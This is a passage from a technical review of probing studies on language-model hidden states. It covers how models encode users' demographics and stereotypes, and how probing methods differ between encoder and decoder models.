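Steering towards a stated identity worked better than steering towards "no information". When Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed the hidden states towards the identity that the user had stated, the models gave that group the highest probability in more than 77% of conversations. When the user had stated none, they pushed towards "no information", and answers to indirect questions such as the festival one mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. A probe could detect from the introductions that a user had stated no identity, but steering along its direction did not make the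 model disregard a stereotype.

### Why do scores fall on real conversations?

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their own attributes. One dataset, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The other has 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 participants in India and the United States. For each attribute, the researchers trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state at every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B.

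The probes beat both guessing and always choosing the most common group, but only in some of the later layers. On PRISM, Gemma's education probe did not do so in any layer. The best macro F1, which weights every group equally, was about 40 when the probe had to distinguish all the groups and about 70 when it had to distinguish two groups of equal size. The probes for English proficiency did best, and writing shows a person's proficiency more directly than their age.

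These scores are far below Chen and colleagues' 0.94 to 0.98, and the data probably explain much of the difference. The model that wrote the synthetic conversations was instructed to reflect the user's gender in every one, but a real person asking for a café recommendation may reveal nothing. About three quarters of the conversations in the second dataset also began with a message that the participants had been given, so they had fewer chances to reveal something about themselves. The gap between synthetic and everyday conversations may therefore be smaller than these results suggest.

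A probe can predict a user's age group better than chance by detecting only the topic of conversation, whether the conversations are real or invented by a model. Suppose younger and older users each contribute 500 real conversations, and 160 of the younger users and 40 of the older ones discuss looking for a job. The rule "younger if the conversation is about job hunting, otherwise older" gets 160 + 460 of the 1,000 right, or 62%. If a model instead invents the conversations and has 400 of the younger users and 50 of the older ones discuss job hunting, the same rule gets 400 + 450 right, or 85%. The invented data exaggerate a real tendency, so a probe that detects only topic can appear much better at detecting age.

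Neplenbroek and colleagues found that younger PRISM users discussed job hunting more often, and that topic predicted the models' advice better than the user's group did. They also added a question to each conversation asking what salary to request, then compared the figures Gemma recommended to the two users in each pair.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
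| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

The numbers are average differences between the two recommendations. Changing the topic adds about $170 to $190, while changing the group adds $25 or less. A probe that predicts a user's group through the topic might therefore detect something that affects the model's advice, but calling it a probe for age or ethnicity would be misleading.

Class imbalance makes scores hard to compare across attributes. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a larger decoder-only model, to identify the PRISM users' attributes. It was right 68.4% of the time on ethnicity, where always choosing the most common answer would score 73.2%, and 70.4% of the time on English proficiency, where the same baseline would score 58.9%. Of the seven attributes, it beat this baseline only on gender and English proficiency. Balancing the data removes the problem but changes the task. A macro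 F1 of 70 on two equal groups is not evidence of more information than a score of 40 on several unequal ones, because choosing between two groups is easier.

When a dataset has many texts per person, the same person's texts can also end up in both the training and test data. A probe can then score well by learning to recognize that person's interests or habits, without finding anything that applies to the group. PRISM has about five conversations per participant, and politicians write far more posts than that.

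### Names and writing style

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared an explicit cue to gender with an implicit one. They took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style used features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other removed or replaced them. The researchers also told the model to sign off with either a name common among men or one common among women.

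They then trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states, averaged over all the tokens in the request. Accuracy peaked at layer 5, at 0.988 for the style and 0.717 for the gender of the name. They concluded that the model encodes explicit cues to gender much more weakly than implicit ones.

The 0.988 is a score for identifying which version GPT-4 wrote, not for predicting anyone's gender. The rewriting deliberately added the telltale words, so a text-only baseline would probably score very well too.

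The 0.717 may also understate how well the model represents names. A name contributes only one or a few tokens to the average, while hedges and pronouns can occur throughout the request. The study used a short list of common names, so a classifier with access to the text would only have to look the name up. The probe's lower score could come from averaging the tokens rather than from how the model represents names.

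The probes' chance-level scores at layer 0 are similarly puzzling, because an average of input vectors is close to a word count, and a linear probe should be able to detect "maybe" in it. One possible cause is that the fitting procedure penalizes large weights, which a probe needs when its inputs are very small numbers. If so, the jump to 0.962 at layer 1 is due more to the scale of the vectors than to anything the model computed there.

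The effects on the models' writing are more persuasive. Requests in the style associated with women received simpler and less formal responses, while the name made almost no difference. Van Koevering and Field link the name's lack of effect to the weak encoding of names, but their behavioral results come from GPT-4 unless they state otherwise, and their probes were run on Llama. Steering Llama along the style probe's direction produced more hedging, but only within a narrow range of steering strengths, beyond which the text became incoherent.

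### Stereotypes and mentions of race

A study of stereotypes has to separate whether a model encodes which group a text mentions from whether it associates that group with a trait. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tried to do this by changing only the answer to a question about a fixed text. In one item, a grandson and a grandfather are booking a cab by phone, and the text states that the grandson is struggling. The question is who was not comfortable using the phone. One version ends with the correct answer, the grandson, and the other with the stereotyped answer, the grandfather. A linear probe has to distinguish the two versions.

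The researchers used items in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish covering six social categories, including age, disability and socioeconomic status. The probes' average macro F1 peaked in the middle layers or somewhat above them, at 0.845 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.894 on Qwen3-8B and 0.899 on Gemma-2-9B. With shuffled labels, the probes performed at chance.

But shuffled labels cannot show which difference between the versions the probe uses. In every pair, the stereotyped answer is also the wrong one, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the answer contradicts the text, even if the model had no stereotype about grandfathers. Because many items in this kind of benchmark share a template, the probe might also learn which answers are usually the stereotyped ones. Testing on categories the probe was not trained on, and adding pairs in which the wrong answer goes against the stereotype, would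 help separate these explanations.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also estimated how strongly each layer influenced the models' choice of answer. They used attribution patching, which approximates the effect of replacing one input's hidden states with another's. In all three models, influence peaked at the final layer, 36% to 53% of the network's depth after the probe scores peaked. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the two methods compared different pairs of inputs and the final layer feeds directly into the output. The gap is still a good reason not to choose a layer for intervention by probe accuracy alone.

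Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B represent mentions of race and ethnicity. They first trained linear probes on machine-generated statements about minorities to identify which of four groups each statement was about, with about 75% accuracy on each model. Many such statements name the group outright, so the probe detects what the text mentions and should be compared with a baseline that uses only the text.

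Their results on clinical notes show more about what a probe's direction represents. Some notes mention a patient's race directly, and others indirectly, through a language or country of origin. To interpret a direction, the researchers found the words that the model's output layer associates with it most strongly. For Black patients, direct mentions gave words such as "African" and "black", while indirect mentions gave "Haiti" and "Caribbean". For white patients, indirect mentions gave "Russian" and "Moscow", presumably because the notes that mentioned a white patient's language or origin were often about people from Russia. A researcher who labelled that direction "white" would be mistaking a feature of this set of notes for the model's representation of a racial group.

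The notes were also badly unbalanced, with no patients labeled as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and only three labeled as Native American or Alaska Native, so Hu and colleagues had to drop both categories. When they altered the individual units most closely aligned with the probes' directions, some biased predictions changed, but substantial effects remained. The information a linear probe represents as one direction seems to be spread across many parts of the network.

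### Can encoders and decoders be compared on these tasks?

To predict gender, Lauscher and colleagues trained an MLP on averaged hidden states from RoBERTa-large, which reached an F1 score of 80.68 on real posts. Chen and colleagues added a sentence to invented conversations and trained a linear probe on a single token after it, which reached an accuracy of 0.94 in Llama-2-Chat. Llama-2-Chat is also many times larger than RoBERTa-large. Any of these differences could account for the gap, so the higher score doesn't show that decoder-only models encode more about people.

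Lauscher and colleagues note that they mainly tested models trained to fill in masked words and that other training objectives might give different results. The studies of Llama, Gemma and Qwen above do not resolve this, because they use different texts and labels. Few studies test both architectures on the same social task, so it is unclear whether the slow learning and weak layer pattern in RoBERTa are general or specific to encoders. A useful comparison would give the same posts to an encoder and a decoder of similar size, put all of each author's posts in either the training or the test data, and report a text-only baseline for both models.

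Such an experiment could compare how well the two kinds of model encode an author's attributes, and a similar one could compare how they encode stereotypes. Comparing their assumptions about a user would be difficult because BERT and RoBERTa do not hold conversations. The encoder studies therefore provide no finding about those assumptions that could carry over to decoder-only models.

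## What has to change when the probed model is a decoder?

In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, and the sentence means that old people crew the boat. A probe on an encoder can label "man" correctly because the hidden state for "man" can draw on "the boat" and the end of the sentence. In a decoder-only model, that hidden state can draw only on "The old man", which is nearly always a noun phrase, so "noun" is the best guess. If the probe outputs "noun", the error may come from missing input rather than a gap in what the model has learned about grammar.

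In "The old man the boat.", "man" is a verb, but the encoder needs the full stop as well as the words to determine this. The same five words can also begin a sentence in which "man" is a noun, such as "The old man the boat carried was asleep".

Garg's ceiling, the best possible score from everything the model received, is a useful way to think about such errors. If the word and its left-hand context determine the tag for 950 of 1,000 test words, and the most likely tag is correct for 30 of the other 50, the decoder's ceiling is 98%. The encoder's ceiling is 100% if the full sentence determines every tag. A decoder probe that scores 97% is then closer to its ceiling than an encoder probe that scores 98%. Researchers could estimate the decoder's ceiling by running an encoder on sentences cut off after the target word, though an encoder trained on complete passages may handle fragments badly.

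### Which token should the probe read?

When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, such as "ling", "u" and "istics", an encoder's hidden state for any piece can draw on the others. In a decoder, the state for "ling" can't draw on the later pieces, so the last piece's state is the natural one to give the probe. Averaging the states of all the pieces also works, but it includes states computed without the whole word.

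Reading the last piece doesn't help with "man", because its part of speech depends on the words that follow. The probe could instead read a later token, such as the full stop. That state can draw on the whole sentence, but the probe would also need the state for "man" to identify which word to tag. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because storing the part of speech of "man" at the full stop has no obvious use for the model.

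To probe a decoder for a property of a whole text, one can use the last token's hidden state, which is the only one that can draw on the whole text. The usual alternative is to average the hidden states of all the tokens. In *LLM2Vec* (2024), BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues compared the two on 15 tasks, such as search, clustering and judging sentence similarity, along with a weighted average in which later tokens count for more. The table gives average scores for three decoder-only models with their causal masks in place.

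| Model | Last token | Average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B | 27.7 | 33.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.2 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 43.0 | 44.0 |

The weighted average probably does best because later hidden states have more context. But most of these tasks compare vectors directly, without training a classifier on them. A probe can learn to ignore information in the last token's state that is irrelevant to the label, so the last token may work better for probing than it does on these tasks. Averaging also dilutes cues that occur in only one or two tokens, as it may have done with the names in Van Koevering and Field's study.

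### Recognizing names in GPT-2

In *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, Popovič and Färber (2024) adapted a word-level task to decoders without changing the models. Their system, EMBER, finds the names in a text and classifies each by type, such as person, place or event. In "the New York Film Festival", all four words of the name should be labelled "event", but when the decoder has processed only "the New York", the best guess is "place".

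EMBER deals with this by using two probes, both MLPs:

1. A type probe reads each token's hidden state at one layer and predicts a type.
2. A span probe predicts where names begin and end from the model's attention weights. To test whether "New York Film Festival" is a complete name, it reads the weights from the token after "Festival" back to "New". In GPT-2 XL, there are 1,200 of these, one for each attention head in each layer.
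3. EMBER gives the whole name the type predicted at its last token.

The span probe reads the token after the name because it is often unclear where a name ends until the next word appears. At "York", for example, the name could be complete or could continue with "Film". EMBER's labels therefore come one token late, but they use a little context from the right of the name.

Labeling each token separately gave GPT-2 XL an F1 of 71.1 on the validation data of CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text. Combining the two probes raised it to 90.5. On OntoNotes, which has more types of name, the F1 rose from 64.4 to 79.4. On test data, the combined probes scored 85.1 on CoNLL-2003 and 79.3 on OntoNotes, compared with more than 90 for the best fine-tuned encoders.

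Finding the names was harder than classifying them. Given the correct spans, the type probe reached an F1 of 95.5 on CoNLL-2003 and 92.7 on OntoNotes using only each name's last token. So the last token usually carries enough information to identify the name's type before the model has read the rest of the sentence. But in "Harry Potter is a book title. The book is titled Harry Potter", EMBER labels the first mention as a person and the second, correctly, as a work of art.

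The scores also depended on how many attention weights the span probe received. GPT-2 XL outperformed two models with about four times as many parameters, and Popovič and Färber suggest that this is because it has more attention heads. The Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters have the same number of heads and scored 81.7 and 82.3 on CoNLL-2003, while the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion versions have more heads and scored 84.6 and 83.9. Differences in score between these models therefore partly reflect the size of the probe's input, not just how much information about names each model encodes.

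The causal mask also makes probing more efficient during generation, because the hidden states of earlier tokens never change and EMBER needs to process only the newest token. EMBER slowed GPT-2 XL's generation by about 1%, while running a separate encoder after every token slowed it by 44%.

But probes trained on existing text may not work as well on text the model generates. Popovič and Färber had GPT-2 XL continue 50 news texts and labeled the names by hand. EMBER found and correctly classified 79% of the names in the original texts but only 65% of those in the continuations. The type probe did equally well on both, so the problem lay with the span probe. Retraining it on generated text, labeled by another model, nearly closed the gap, although accuracy on the original texts fell. The researchers conclude that attention weights differ between existing and generated text. To check whether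 the drop occurred because the generated texts were longer, they ignored most attention between distant tokens, but recall still fell by 12 points. The test had only 91 names in the originals and 297 in the continuations, and a penalty on repeated words may have made the continuations unusual.

### What does an added prompt measure?

Chen and colleagues add the prompt "I think the age of this user is" after the conversation. This suits a decoder because the prompt's last token can draw on the whole conversation, and its wording indicates which attribute matters. However, the probe then tests what the model computes when prompted rather than what it has already stored.

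Suppose a text mentions 14 boxes of 12 eggs, and a researcher adds "The total number of eggs is". The model may compute the total, 168, only while processing the added words. A probe at "is" could then recover the total even though none of the hidden states for the original text contained it.

In an encoder, adding a prompt after a text could change every hidden state in the text. A decoder's causal mask prevents this, so a researcher can run the model once and compare a probe at the end of the original text with one at the end of the prompt. If only the second succeeds, the model probably computed the probed property in response to the prompt, or gathered it from earlier tokens that the first probe did not read.

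Chen and colleagues come close to this comparison with two sets of probes. The probes at the end of the added prompt scored 1 to 3 percentage points higher than those at the end of the user's message. Most of what could be detected with the prompt was therefore already detectable without it.

In a decoder, an added prompt also lets researchers read the model's answer from its next-word probabilities. Neplenbroek and colleagues used the same prompt in their work on stereotypes, and also measured which demographic group was most probable as the next word. In one test, users stated their age and then discussed neutral topics for six rounds. By the end, the stated age group was still the most probable in about 90% of conversations for all three models, but the age probe's score on OLMo had fallen to 67%.

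A decoder calculates its next-word probabilities from the final hidden state at that position, so OLMo's final state still distinguished the age groups in most conversations. The fall is therefore more likely to come from training the probe on one-line introductions than from a loss of age information in the model. The comparison is not exact, because the 67% is an average over probes on the last five layers. It still shows that checking a prompted probe against the model's own next-word probabilities is useful.

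### Is the last layer a good default?

A decoder's output layer turns each token's final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. In "The old man", the final state at "man" therefore has to produce high scores for continuations such as "was" or "who". It only has to preserve the part of speech of "man" in a form that a linear probe can read if that helps with the prediction.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared every layer of several models on many text-embedding tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

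Part of that advantage is to be expected, because a model has many intermediate layers and only one final layer. If all 24 layers were equally good, the best score among the first 23 would usually beat the final layer's score by chance. Chance is unlikely to produce a 16% improvement, but it could explain some of the smaller ones. Researchers should therefore choose the layer using development data, not test data.

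Preparing the next token cannot be the whole explanation either. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), which discusses the same results, notes that the pattern also appears in BERT, as it did in Jawahar and colleagues' results on sentence length. BERT's final layers also prepare a prediction, but of hidden words in the same passage. The effect does not require the causal mask, since *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) found an advantage of at least 2% for the best intermediate layer even in a decoder converted to use context on both sides.

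The type probes in EMBER are more direct evidence, because they are ordinary probes on frozen decoders. Popovič and Färber chose the best layer separately for each of seven models on each of two datasets. In 13 of the 14 cases, it lay between 43% and 75% of the way up the network. The exception was the smallest version of GPT-2 on OntoNotes, where the last layer was best. The best layer also varied with the dataset. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it was layer 36 on one dataset and layer 30 on the other, so a layer chosen for one task may not suit another.

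### A few very large numbers

Hidden states in many decoders contain a few values that are much larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues found some that were around 100,000 times larger than typical values (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024). These large values occur in a few fixed dimensions, often at the first token, and stay nearly constant whatever the text.

Such numbers can distort a probe through regularization, a penalty on large weights that researchers add to stop the probe from fitting accidental patterns. The probe minimizes

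loss + *λ* Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²

where *w*ⱼ is the weight on dimension *j* and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the useful information is in a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.5. To move the probe's score by 2 when the dimension moves by one standard deviation, the weight must be 4, at a cost of 16*λ*. In a dimension with a standard deviation of 200, a weight of 0.01 has the same effect and costs 0.0001*λ*. The penalty makes the second dimension 160,000 times cheaper to use, so the probe may rely on it even if it is much less informative.

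Large values make a probe harder to fit even without a penalty. Most fitting procedures adjust the weights in small steps, and the change to each weight is proportional to the size of its input. A step size small enough for the huge dimension may barely change the other weights.

The usual remedy is to standardize each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated on the training data. Every dimension then has the same spread, so equal effects incur the same regularization penalty. Standardizing might also help with very small inputs, such as those at layer 0 in Van Koevering and Field's study.

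Standardizing works badly if the data mix first tokens with others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hidden states come from first tokens and have a value of 1,000 in some dimension, while the rest vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is about 100, so dividing by it shrinks the standard deviation of the other states to about 0.01. Dropping the first tokens before calculating the mean and standard deviation works better.

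The first token can also make an average depend on the length of the text. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in one dimension and the others are near zero, the average is about 50 for a text of 20 tokens and 25 for a text of 40. A probe could infer the length from this dimension alone, and if older users wrote longer messages, it could appear to detect age.

### Repeating the input or removing the mask

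Researchers have tried two ways of giving a decoder's hidden states access to the text that follows each token. Input repetition feeds the text in twice and probes the hidden states of the second copy. In "The old man the boat. The old man the boat.", the second "man" can attend to the whole first copy, so its hidden state can draw on "the boat". The other method removes the causal mask so that each token can attend to later ones.

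BehnamGhader and colleagues tested mask removal with the standard probing procedure, training linear classifiers on frozen hidden states from the last layer. The classifiers were trained for chunking (marking short phrases such as noun phrases), recognizing names and tagging parts of speech. Because the models had never attended to later tokens, the researchers also tried briefly training them further. They hid some tokens in Wikipedia text and trained the model to predict each one from the hidden state at the previous position.

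| Model | Causal mask | Chunking | Names | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B | kept | 86.1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |
| | removed | 76.5 | 92.2 | 89.2 |
| | removed, with extra training | 90.5 | 96.6 | 92.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | kept | 88.2 | 96.6 | 91.5 |
| | removed | 78.2 | 92.3 | 90.6 |
| | removed, with extra training | 91.6 | 97.2 | 92.6 |
| Mistral 7B | kept | 87.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
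| | removed | 85.7 | 97.1 | 90.7 |
| | removed, with extra training | 91.2 | 97.2 | 92.4 |

Removing the causal mask without extra training usually lowered scores, by as much as 10 points. Mistral was much less affected, and the researchers suspect that its original training included some attention to later tokens. With the extra training, all three models improved on every task, by 3 to 4 points on chunking but only 1 to 1.5 on parts of speech. A word and its left-hand context are usually enough to determine its part of speech, and sentences like "The old man the boat", where later words are needed, are rare.

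These improvements are only a rough measure of what the mask hides. The researchers did not give models that kept their masks the same training, so some of the benefit may have come from the training itself. They also changed which hidden states they read. Because the extra training taught the models to predict a word from the position before it, the researchers tagged "man" in "old man" using the state for "old".

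The same study reports that decoders with their masks intact beat encoders on all three tasks, but its probes may have underestimated the encoders. BERT-large scored only 75.1 on parts of speech, whereas edge probing on the smaller BERT-base reached 96.7, though on different data and with a more powerful probe that could use every layer. BehnamGhader and colleagues trained each classifier on 12,000 sentences, less than one pass through the training set. Stopping that early could favor models whose hidden states have more dimensions or larger values.

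Repeating the input produced much larger improvements in Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues' *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026). They fine-tuned the models instead of freezing them, so their results show what decoders can learn to do with the extra context, not what a probe would find in the original model. The table gives the average F1 on four word-level tasks, including recognizing names and finding words that describe events.

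| Model | Text once | Text twice | Text five times | Once, mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 73.5 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.4 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.9 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.9 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 78.9 |

RoBERTa-large, an encoder, averaged 78.5. For all seven decoders in the study, adding a second copy of the sentence raised the score by 8 to 15 points. Going from two copies to five changed the average by between −0.6 and 1.5 points, often less than the margin of error. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first repetition, which already gives every token access to the whole sentence, although Kukić and colleagues emphasize the benefit of further repetitions.

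Some of the missing context may have been the rest of the word being labeled. Kukić and colleagues trained and scored the models on the first piece of each word, so when the text was presented once, the model had to label "linguistics" from the hidden state for "ling". BehnamGhader and colleagues averaged all the pieces of each word, which may be one reason they found so much less room for improvement.

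Dukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, offer some support for this explanation. They also scored the first piece of each word, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with and without the mask. Removing it raised F1 by 16 to 17 points on names and about 2 on chunking. BehnamGhader and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with gains of 3 to 4 points on chunking and less than 1 on names. Names are often rare words that tokenizers split into several pieces, so reading only the first piece should lower scores on names most. The studies also differ in their scoring and in whether they fine-tuned the models, so other explanations are possible.

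Dukić and Šnajder instead relate the large improvement on names to grammar. They counted how often the words in each labeled span had grammatical links to words on their right rather than their left. Of their four tasks, names had the highest share of links to the right, at 59%. But chunking had the second highest, at 52%, and improved least. The share of links to the right therefore seems a poor guide to how much the mask hurts performance on a task.

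EMBER also suggests that the choice of token matters a great deal. It reached an F1 of 85.1 on the names in CoNLL-2003 with a frozen GPT-2 XL. In Kukić and colleagues' study, Mistral 7B, a much larger and newer model, reached only 77.9 when it was fine-tuned and received the text once. The comparison is loose because EMBER read each name's type at its last token and also used attention weights, but a careful choice of token may recover much of the performance that the causal mask seems to take away.

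Access to later words does not guarantee that a model will use them. Dukić and Šnajder also trained a small decoder (68 million parameters) from scratch and found that removing its mask during fine-tuning did not improve its performance. In Llama 2 and Mistral, removing the mask from only some layers usually worked better than removing it from all of them. On a restaurant-review task, removing it from every layer of Llama 2 lowered F1 from 48 to 40.

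For probing, input repetition has the advantage of leaving the model's weights unchanged, whereas removing a decoder's mask and training it further produces a different model. But the hidden state for the second "man" comes from a second reading that the model would not normally do. As with an added prompt, a probe there measures what the model can work out after reading the sentence again. BehnamGhader and colleagues tested repetition on frozen models only for sentence-level tasks, where it improved on the weighted average by between 1 and 8 points, and Kukić and colleagues tested it on words only with fine-tuning. A linear probe on the second copy of each sentence in a frozen decoder would show more directly how many of a probe's errors come from missing input.

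## Do the findings from BERT recur in decoder-only models?

Two large studies each ran the same probes on encoders and decoders, and their results appear to disagree. In the first, small encoders do far better than small decoders, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 does worse than BERT on very common words. In the second, BERT and GPT-2 give similar results in most layers. The disagreement seems to come largely from the choice of layer, because the first study probed only the last one.

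Researchers have compared encoders and decoders in this way since they began probing BERT. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) probed ELMo, the first GPT and BERT on sixteen tasks. Most later studies left decoders out.

### Last-layer scores in Holmes

The largest comparison is *Holmes* (2024), in which Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues surveyed the field and then built a benchmark to fill its gaps. They searched about 28,000 papers and identified 274 probing studies, which together covered 289 tasks and 161 models. Researchers had tested BERT on 72% of the tasks and RoBERTa on 42%, but had tested recent decoders such as Pythia and Llama 2 on almost none. Studies that proposed new probing methods, about an eighth of the total, used only 24 models.

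The benchmark has 208 English datasets, which Waldis and colleagues used to test 59 models. They sorted the datasets into five types:

- morphology, such as the agreement of subject and verb;
- syntax, such as parts of speech;
- semantics, such as the role a phrase plays in an event;
- reasoning, such as detecting negation;
- discourse, such as choosing the sentence that comes next.

For each dataset, a linear probe was trained on the model's last layer, with five random starting points. The probe's input is the hidden state of a single word or the average over a phrase or sentence, depending on the task.

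The researchers ranked the models by mean winning rate, the share of comparisons with other models in which a model gets the higher score. They compared architectures at similar sizes using five encoders and six decoders with up to 220 million parameters. The encoders had a winning rate of 52% and the decoders 21%. The gap was widest in morphology and syntax.

These percentages must include comparisons with models outside the two groups, presumably larger ones that often beat both. If the eleven models had been compared only with each other, every win would have been another model's loss, and their average winning rate would have been 50%. It is (5 × 52 + 6 × 21) / 11, or about 35%.

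A winning rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. Suppose an encoder's lead over a decoder is normally distributed across datasets, with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1 point. The encoder then wins on 84% of datasets. The difference between 52% and 21% could therefore reflect a large advantage or a small but very consistent one.

The winning rate of the Pythia decoders rose with size, from about 20% to about 60%, with a jump in morphology and syntax above 500 million parameters. The largest Pythia models therefore won more often than the small encoders did on average. The T5 models, which have both an encoder and a decoder, ranged from 40% to 70%, and Waldis and colleagues take this as further evidence that architecture matters. But T5 and Pythia also differ in their training text and task.

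### Why would a decoder get common words wrong?

Waldis and colleagues compared probes on the 20 most frequent words in three part-of-speech datasets. Probes on BERT and RoBERTa had higher median accuracy than probes on a GPT-2 of similar size, and their accuracy varied less from word to word. Probes on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did better than those on GPT-2 but did not match those on the encoders, though Llama 2 has over 600 times as many parameters as BERT-base.

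The researchers assume, but did not test, that the cause is the missing context on the right. They argue that a decoder's hidden state for "the" depends heavily on the word's position, because a word has less context early in a sentence than later on.

The causal mask does not seem to fully explain why a probe on a decoder would fail on "the". The word is practically always a determiner, so the probe only needs to recognize it, and seeing the later words would not help. A more likely reason is that the last layer has to represent what comes next and identifies the current word less clearly.

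Unlike "the", "to" can have a tag that depends on the next word. Universal Dependencies tags it as a particle in "she went to see him" and as an adposition (a preposition or similar word) in "she went to Paris". A decoder's mask hides the next word, so a probe on "to" cannot get both right. A few such words could lower a decoder's accuracy at any model size. Separate results for "the" and "to" would show which explanation matters more.

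### Two properties across all the layers

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed every layer of 25 models, including three encoders and 21 decoders, for two properties of a word. These were its lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for both "walk" and "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Their linear probe is a ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and has an exact solution, so the result does not depend on training time. When the tokenizer splits a word, the probe uses the last piece.

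The paper has changed considerably between versions, and one of them, titled *Echoes of BERT*, covered eight tasks. The numbers below all come from the version Li and Subramani published in July 2026, which covers only these two properties.

The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on English text at the bottom, middle and top of six models. Goldfish is a small decoder trained on about 200 million tokens, compared with an estimated 8 billion for GPT-2 and 12.6 billion for BERT.

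| Model | Type | Inflection, bottom | Inflection, middle | Inflection, last | Lexeme, bottom | Lexeme, middle | Lexeme, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 85.8 | 66.5 | 50.7 |
| BERT-large | encoder | 93.8 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 89.6 | 73.7 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | decoder | 93.9 | 97.1 | 90.9 | 84.0 | 67.1 | 53.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | decoder | 92.9 | 97.3 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 73.7 | 60.9 |
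| Goldfish | decoder | 93.4 | 97.2 | 94.9 | 92.6 | 75.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | decoder | 91.2 | 97.4 | 96.2 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 74.9 |

Probes give very similar results on BERT-base and GPT-2 Small. In both models, accuracy on the lexeme is highest in the earliest layers and declines steadily in later ones, while accuracy on inflection stays above 90% in every layer. Li and Subramani conclude that Transformers in general retain inflection but gradually lose information about the word's identity.

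The second half of that conclusion fits the newer decoders less well. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on the lexeme falls from 94% at the bottom layer to 69% in the middle, then recovers to 79% three quarters of the way up. Accuracy also recovers between those two points in OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and both sizes of Qwen2.5, but by less. Llama's lexeme score at the top layer is also far above BERT's, but this comparison favors Llama because its hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and BERT-base's have 768, which gives the probe over five times as many weights for each lexeme.

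### How much do these probes say about the models?

An ending such as "-ed" usually reveals a word's inflection without any context. The probes score 91% to 94% at the bottom of the network, where the hidden states contain little or no information from the surrounding words. A high score in every layer may therefore mean only that every layer preserves some trace of the word's form.

The results from early in training suggest the same thing. Li and Subramani probed copies of Pythia 6.9B saved at different stages, beginning after a single training step, when a network has learned practically nothing. They report that accuracy on inflection was uniformly high. They describe inflection as stabilizing early in training, but much of the accuracy seems to have been available before training. Selectivity did rise with training, mostly in the first few saved copies, so the models came to represent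 inflection differently.

Probes for inflection improve by similar amounts between the bottom and middle layers in both kinds of model, which is better evidence that BERT's behavior recurs. The improvement is 4.3 points for BERT-base, 3.2 for GPT-2 Small, 3.8 for Goldfish and 6.2 for Llama.

The lexeme task is close to pure lookup, since the probe has to learn a separate label for each dictionary form. A control task requires the same with random labels, so selectivity is low. On BERT-base and GPT-2 Small, the probes scored only 9 to 17 points higher on lexemes than on random labels. This lead presumably comes from related forms, because a probe that has learned the label for "walk" may be able to apply it to "walked". When lexeme probes do worse in deeper layers, the word's identity has become harder to recover with a linear probe, but the model may still represent the word's meaning.

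Li and Subramani also tried to steer inflection. They took the difference between the average hidden states of two categories, such as past tense and "-ing" forms, added it to the hidden state of a word like "jumped", and checked whether their probe assigned the word to the other category. In most models, it did so for 98% to 100% of words. This is much weaker evidence than steering a chatbot's answers because, as the researchers acknowledge, they did not measure the models' output. The probe can separate the two averages, so moving a hidden state from one towards the other will change the probe's prediction, whatever the model does with the information.

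The paper did find a large difference in geometry between models, but it does not separate encoders from decoders. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, one or two directions account for most of the variation between hidden states, because a few dimensions have very large values. BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma, Llama and OLMo 2 show no such collapse. The abstract links the collapse to weaker steering, but the text describes a clear drop in steering only for DeBERTa-v3-Large, an encoder that doesn't collapse. Probes still predicted inflection with 97% accuracy in the middle of GPT-2, despite the collapse.

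### Do the two studies conflict?

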